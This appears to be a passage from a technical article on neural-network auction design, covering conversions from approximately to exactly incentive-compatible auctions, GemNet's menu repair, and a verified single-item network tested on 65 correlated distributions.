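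To make the swap, the seller replaces every 5 with a 4 and half of the 4s with a 5, then runs the original auction on the replacements. The replacements occur exactly as often as the real values, so rivals face the same odds and the item never sells twice. Conitzer and colleagues instead cite Border's theorem, arguing that a swap leaves the average chance of winning unchanged. An unchanged average alone wouldn't be enough, since the impossible rule with chances of 1/3, 1/3 and 1 also implies the right number of sales on average.

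The repaired auction is only BIC. If the seller reduces the payment for a bid of 8 by the same amount against either low bid, a bidder with value 8 who knows that the rival has value 4 can gain 0.07 by bidding 5. In this example the seller can do better by keeping the new winners and charging by Myerson's formula, because a higher bid now never lowers the chance of winning against any rival bid. The auction is then DSIC and earns 4.9875.

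The method can also turn a deterministic auction into a lottery, since half of the bidders with value 4 keep their own outcome. If all values are equally likely, the seller can swap outcomes completely and needs no lottery. Identical bidders are still treated equally on average if the original auction treats them alike and the seller applies the same changes to each.

### How much the conversion can cost

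Conitzer and colleagues prove that their conversion never lowers welfare. It lowers revenue by at most ε times the number of possible values for each bidder, summed over all bidders. In the running example, this limit is 0.60 and the actual loss was 0.05.

The number of values matters because one price cut can force another. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to be any of $m$ types, and service $j$ is priced at $j\varepsilon$. Type $j$ values service $j$ at exactly its price and service $j-1$ at almost as much, so he gains about $\varepsilon$ by buying the cheaper one. To stop type 2 from doing so, the seller must cut the price of service 2 to about $\varepsilon$. Type 3 then gains even more from buying service 2, so the seller must cut the price of service 3 further, and so on until every service is priced at about $\varepsilon$. The seller loses about $(m-1)\varepsilon/2$ on average.

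In the published version of this example, each buyer values the two services equally, so the seller could withdraw every second service and lose only about ε/2, without reducing welfare. The result holds if each buyer slightly prefers his own service, as above.

RegretNet's average regret is a weaker starting point for the conversion than ε-BIC. Conitzer and colleagues prove the same limit on lost revenue for average regret when all values are equally likely, but the limit is often too loose to help. For example, a bidder with 11 possible values for each of two items has 121 possible types. With two such bidders and an average regret of 0.001, the conversion could reduce revenue by up to 0.242, more than a quarter of the 0.878 that RegretNet earns with uniform values.

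If some types are rare, a small average regret can hide a very expensive repair. Suppose a buyer is one of three types:

| Share of buyers | Value of service A | Value of service B | Value of service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.95% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 49.95% | 0 | 9.99 | 10 |

The seller assigns each type his favourite service and charges 1 for A, 10 for B and 10 for C, which earns about 5.50. Only the rare buyer can gain by lying, so average regret is just 0.009. To make this truthful while keeping every buyer in his favourite service, the seller must cut the price of B to 1.01 and then the price of C to 1.02, and revenue falls to about 1.01. If she instead stops offering B, the rare buyer takes A, and revenue falls by only 0.009 and welfare by 0.00001. Conitzer and colleagues' impossibility result for average regret rests on a similar chain and applies only if welfare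 may not fall at all.

### Converting from samples

Conitzer and colleagues assume that the seller knows a bidder's average chance of winning and average payment for every value. Computing these exactly means averaging over every combination of the rivals' types, which can take too long when there are many bidders. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2020) avoids this calculation by requiring only that the seller run the auction repeatedly and draw random types.

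For each bidder, the auctioneer draws a batch of random types, adds the reported type to it, and draws a second batch of types to serve as stand-ins. She matches the two batches to maximize the total amount that types in the first would gain, on average, by playing the auction as their stand-ins. The bidder then plays as the stand-in matched to his reported type, at a slight discount. He also pays for any gain that his place in the matching takes from the other types in his batch, which makes it best for him to report honestly.

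However, she can only estimate the gains, and even a small error can break exact truthfulness. For example, two matches may have the same positive average gain, but one has results that vary widely and the other has no variation. She would always make the match with no variation, but an unlucky sample may suggest that the other would bring a loss, and she would then leave the bidder unmatched.

Cai and colleagues solve this by choosing the matching at random, with better matches more likely. They use a Bernoulli factory, which turns flips of a coin with an unknown bias into flips of a new coin whose bias is an exact function of the original coin's bias. The seller can therefore draw matches with exactly the right probabilities without knowing the average gains.

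With $n$ bidders and values between 0 and 1, this loses at most a constant times $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ in revenue. If the seller knows the full distributions and each bidder has at most $m$ types, another version loses at most a constant times $nm\varepsilon$. Both versions produce BIC auctions with lotteries, and their running time grows polynomially with the number of types, which is very large when there are many items.

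Matching can also lose more than swapping. In an example with 100 equally likely types, Conitzer and colleagues' conversion loses 0.01ε, while earlier matching methods lose at least 0.12ε.

### From nearly DSIC to exactly DSIC

An ε-DSIC auction is also ε-BIC, so a seller can use either conversion on it, but the resulting auction is only BIC. For one item and independent values, Manelli and Vincent's theorem guarantees that some DSIC auction has the same interim payoffs as the BIC one. In this setting, a seller who cares only about revenue can run Myerson's auction, which earns at least as much as any BIC auction.

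This second step can fail with several items. Conitzer and colleagues adapt an example by Andrew Yao in which two bidders value each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An ε-BIC auction earns slightly more than 3.1875, while the best DSIC auction earns 3.125. Converting the ε-BIC auction to a DSIC one therefore loses more than 0.0625 in revenue, however small ε is.

The example doesn't rule out a conversion that starts from ε-DSIC, because a bidder in Yao's auction may gain a lot by misreporting once he knows the other bids. Conitzer and colleagues list the conversion from small average regret to DSIC as an open problem. Wang and colleagues also know of no such conversion, and note that the matching method doesn't provide one.

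For any fixed, finite set of values, the flow argument from the previous section gives a ceiling on revenue. With the best weights on the truth-telling constraints, this ceiling equals the highest revenue a DSIC auction can earn. If bidders can gain up to ε by misreporting, the ceiling rises by at most ε times the sum of those weights. In the running example, the weights sum to 13/6, so an ε-DSIC auction earns at most $5+2.17\,\varepsilon$, and some DSIC auction earns at most $2.17\,\varepsilon$ less than it does.

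But the sum tends to grow with the number of possible values, and finding the DSIC auction this way means solving a linear program over every list of values. To be practical for several bidders and items, a conversion would have to keep the loss small as the possible values become more closely spaced, and run in a reasonable time. The pipelines below reach DSIC by using networks designed from the start for the repair.

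### GemNet's menus

GemNet gives each bidder a menu that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Each entry lists a chance of getting each item and a price, and the auction picks the entry that is best for the bidder according to her bid. Any DSIC auction can take this form, so using menus doesn't by itself rule out the best auction.

The menus can conflict, though. Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and each faces a price of 4.90 when the other bids 5. If both value the item at 5, both choose to buy it. The seller can't fix this by scaling down their chances of winning. If the cut to bidder 1's chance depended on bidder 2's choice, it would also depend on bidder 1's own bid, because that bid affects bidder 2's menu. Bidder 1 could then change what he is offered, and he might gain by lying.

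Wang and colleagues penalise conflicts during training, then remove the rest by changing prices. They lay a grid over the possible values and fix bidder 2's bid at a grid point. For each of bidder 1's possible values, they work out what bidder 2 would choose and which entries this makes unavailable to bidder 1. An integer program then finds the smallest price changes that make bidder 1 prefer an available entry to every unavailable one. In the example, this raises bidder 1's price from 4.90 to just above 5. They repeat the process for bidder 2 using bidder 1's new prices, and in the example nothing else has to change. The program always has a solution, because every entry's price can be raised until the bidder prefers to buy nothing.

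Bidders' menu choices could still conflict when their bids fall between grid points, so the program adds a safety margin based on how fast the network's menus can change. When the auction runs, each bidder gets the price changes from the grid point nearest to the other bidders' bids. His own bid doesn't affect his menu, so the auction is exactly DSIC for all values, including those between grid points.

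A direct version of the integer program would be very slow, because it needs 548,866 yes-or-no variables on average for just two bidders and two items. The trained menus rarely conflict, so Wang and colleagues can leave most choices as they are, which reduces the average to 28. They scaled GemNet to eight bidders and ten items, for bidders who add up the values of their items or want only one item.

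GemNet earned more than the affine maximisers in every setting tested, and the certified ceilings in the previous section show that it gives up little revenue.

GemNet may use lotteries, and changing prices can break equal treatment. In the example, bidder 1 must now pay more than 5 while bidder 2 still pays 4.90, only because the seller adjusted bidder 1's menu first. If the bidders are identical, the seller can restore equal treatment by publicly shuffling their names before they bid.

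### A verified network for one item

Guo and colleagues design auctions that are both DSIC and deterministic for selling one item to bidders with correlated values, a setting where the best deterministic auction is hard to compute. They train a network to choose the winner and compute the payments afterwards.

The training target is a greedy rule based on marginal profit, which Papadimitriou and Pierrakos introduced. Fix the other bids, and let $F$ and $f$ be the distribution and density of bidder $i$'s value given those bids. If the seller may not charge bidder $i$ less than $x$, the most she can earn from him is

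$$R(x)=\max_{x'\ge x}\;x'\bigl(1-F(x')\bigr).$$

The marginal profit at $x$ is $-R'(x)/f(x)$. For a regular distribution it equals the virtual value, or zero where the virtual value is negative. The greedy rule gives the item to the bidder with the highest marginal profit. With correlated values, a higher bid also changes what the seller believes about the rivals, which may raise a rival's marginal profit by more than the bidder's own. A bidder can then lose the item by bidding more, so the greedy rule is usually not truthful. Its average marginal profit is still an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful auction.

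The pipeline has five steps:

1. **Train.** The network outputs a score for each bidder and one for keeping the item. A softmax turns the scores into chances, and training raises the average marginal profit of the winner.
2. **Pick one winner.** The finished auction drops the softmax and gives the item to the bidder with the highest score, or keeps it if "unsold" has the highest score.
3. **Verify.** An integer program searches for the largest gap between a bid that wins and a higher bid that loses, with the other bids held fixed. If every such gap is zero, a higher bid never makes a winner lose, which rules out even the 2ε gap that near-truthfulness allows.
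4. **Retrain.** If the program finds violations, further training penalises them. The designer can also start again with new random weights.
5. **Raise offers.** If violations remain, the auction corrects them after the bids arrive. It finds the highest bid at which the winner would still have lost and makes that his minimum price.

Suppose that, against certain rival bids, bidder 1 wins with bids from 0.40 to 0.50, loses from 0.50 to 0.55 and wins again above 0.55. The auction raises his price from 0.40 to 0.55. If his value is 0.45, he no longer wins, and the item stays unsold.

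The auction may raise the price again if a higher price would earn more given the other bids. For example, if bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and his price is 0.30, the auction raises it to 0.50. Neither increase can make another bidder win, so the auction never sells the item twice. The winner pays the final price, which does not depend on his own bid.

### Why the network has to be tiny

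The verification program represents each hidden unit as an on/off switch, as Curry and colleagues did to certify regret. Guo and colleagues use two hidden layers of 20 units each. The program compares two runs of the network, one for each bid, so it has 80 switches and up to $2^{80}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them individually, but verification quickly becomes impractical as networks grow.

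The network's small size also helps it learn a truthful rule. A small network cannot reproduce every irregularity in the greedy rule, so it tends to learn the broad pattern, which often has no violations. With two bidders, one training run was enough for every distribution except two that Guo and colleagues had designed to be difficult. With three to five bidders, at least 60% of runs passed verification without repair.

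They also made a truthful version of RegretNet by verifying its allocation network, discarding its payment network and recomputing the payments. This version had two hidden layers of 50 units, and verification with five bidders took 21 to 100 minutes.

Designers could instead use an architecture in which raising a bid always helps the bidder win, as in MyersonNet, but this excludes some good auctions when values are correlated. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, bidder 1's value is 1 and bidder 2's is zero. In the second, bidder 1's value is 0.50 and bidder 2's is slightly above zero. The seller can earn 0.75 on average by charging bidder 1 his value in each case. In MyersonNet, bidder 1's price can never fall as bidder 2's bid rises, so the seller can earn barely more than 0.50 on average.

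### Revenue on 65 distributions

Guo and colleagues tested 65 correlated distributions. They generated 40 at random, based seven on magic squares, designed 12 to be difficult, built three from market data and defined three by smooth formulas. The main comparisons use 17 of these for two bidders and ten each for three and five bidders. The table shows how far average revenue fell below the greedy upper bound:

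| Bidders | Guo and colleagues' network | Truthful RegretNet | Second-price auction with the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The bound may be higher than any truthful auction can reach, so the true losses could be even smaller. With five bidders, the truthful RegretNet earned less than the second-price auction. But Guo and colleagues did little to tune it and gave it the same number of training steps as their own, smaller network. RegretNet also learns from samples alone, while their network needs the exact distribution to compute marginal profits.

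The full pipeline mattered most for the two hardest distributions. On one of them, the best result from 100 training runs that passed verification without repair was 0.452. Retraining and raising offers increased the best result to 0.463, against a bound of 0.468.

The three market distributions came from eBay auctions of handheld computers, auctions for the right to build blocks on Ethereum, and a US electricity market. The network's average gap was 2.0%, compared with 22% for the second-price auction. These results show how much a seller could gain by using the correlation if she knew it exactly. The eBay distribution comes from only 13 auctions between the same two bidders. Guo and colleagues also tested the network on the distribution they had used to train it, and they treated past bids as true values, although bidders in those markets may have had reasons not to bid their true values.

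The method also works for several identical units when each bidder wants only one. With two units, it fell 0.67% short of the bound on average, compared with 5.1% for a standard auction with the best reserve price. It doesn't cover auctions of different items, but GemNet, which is more general, does.

### Whether raising offers preserves equal treatment

Guo and colleagues' networks have separate weights for each bidder, so they generally don't treat bidders alike. A designer could replace them with a symmetric network such as the one in EquivariantNet. If every bidder's minimum price then comes from the same calculation, raising offers preserves equal treatment. Raising them further to the most profitable price preserves it only if the seller uses the same conditional distribution for every bidder, even when the bidders' distributions differ. Otherwise, two bidders who face the same rival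 bids could get different prices.

Treating bidders equally can make the repair lose more revenue. Suppose a symmetric network gives the item to a bidder who bids 0.40 over one who bids 0.50. If the lower bidder raised his bid to 0.50, the two scores would be equal, so he would not clearly win. The repair must therefore raise his price to at least 0.50, which is more than he bid, and the item goes unsold. This happens whenever a lower bid beats a higher one, so the repaired auction can sell only to the highest bidder.

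For a distribution with a valuable pool, this repair brings back the conflict among optimal revenue, determinism, anonymity and DSIC. When the values in the running example vary slightly to avoid exact ties, a symmetric network repaired this way can earn at most 4.61 of the optimal 5.
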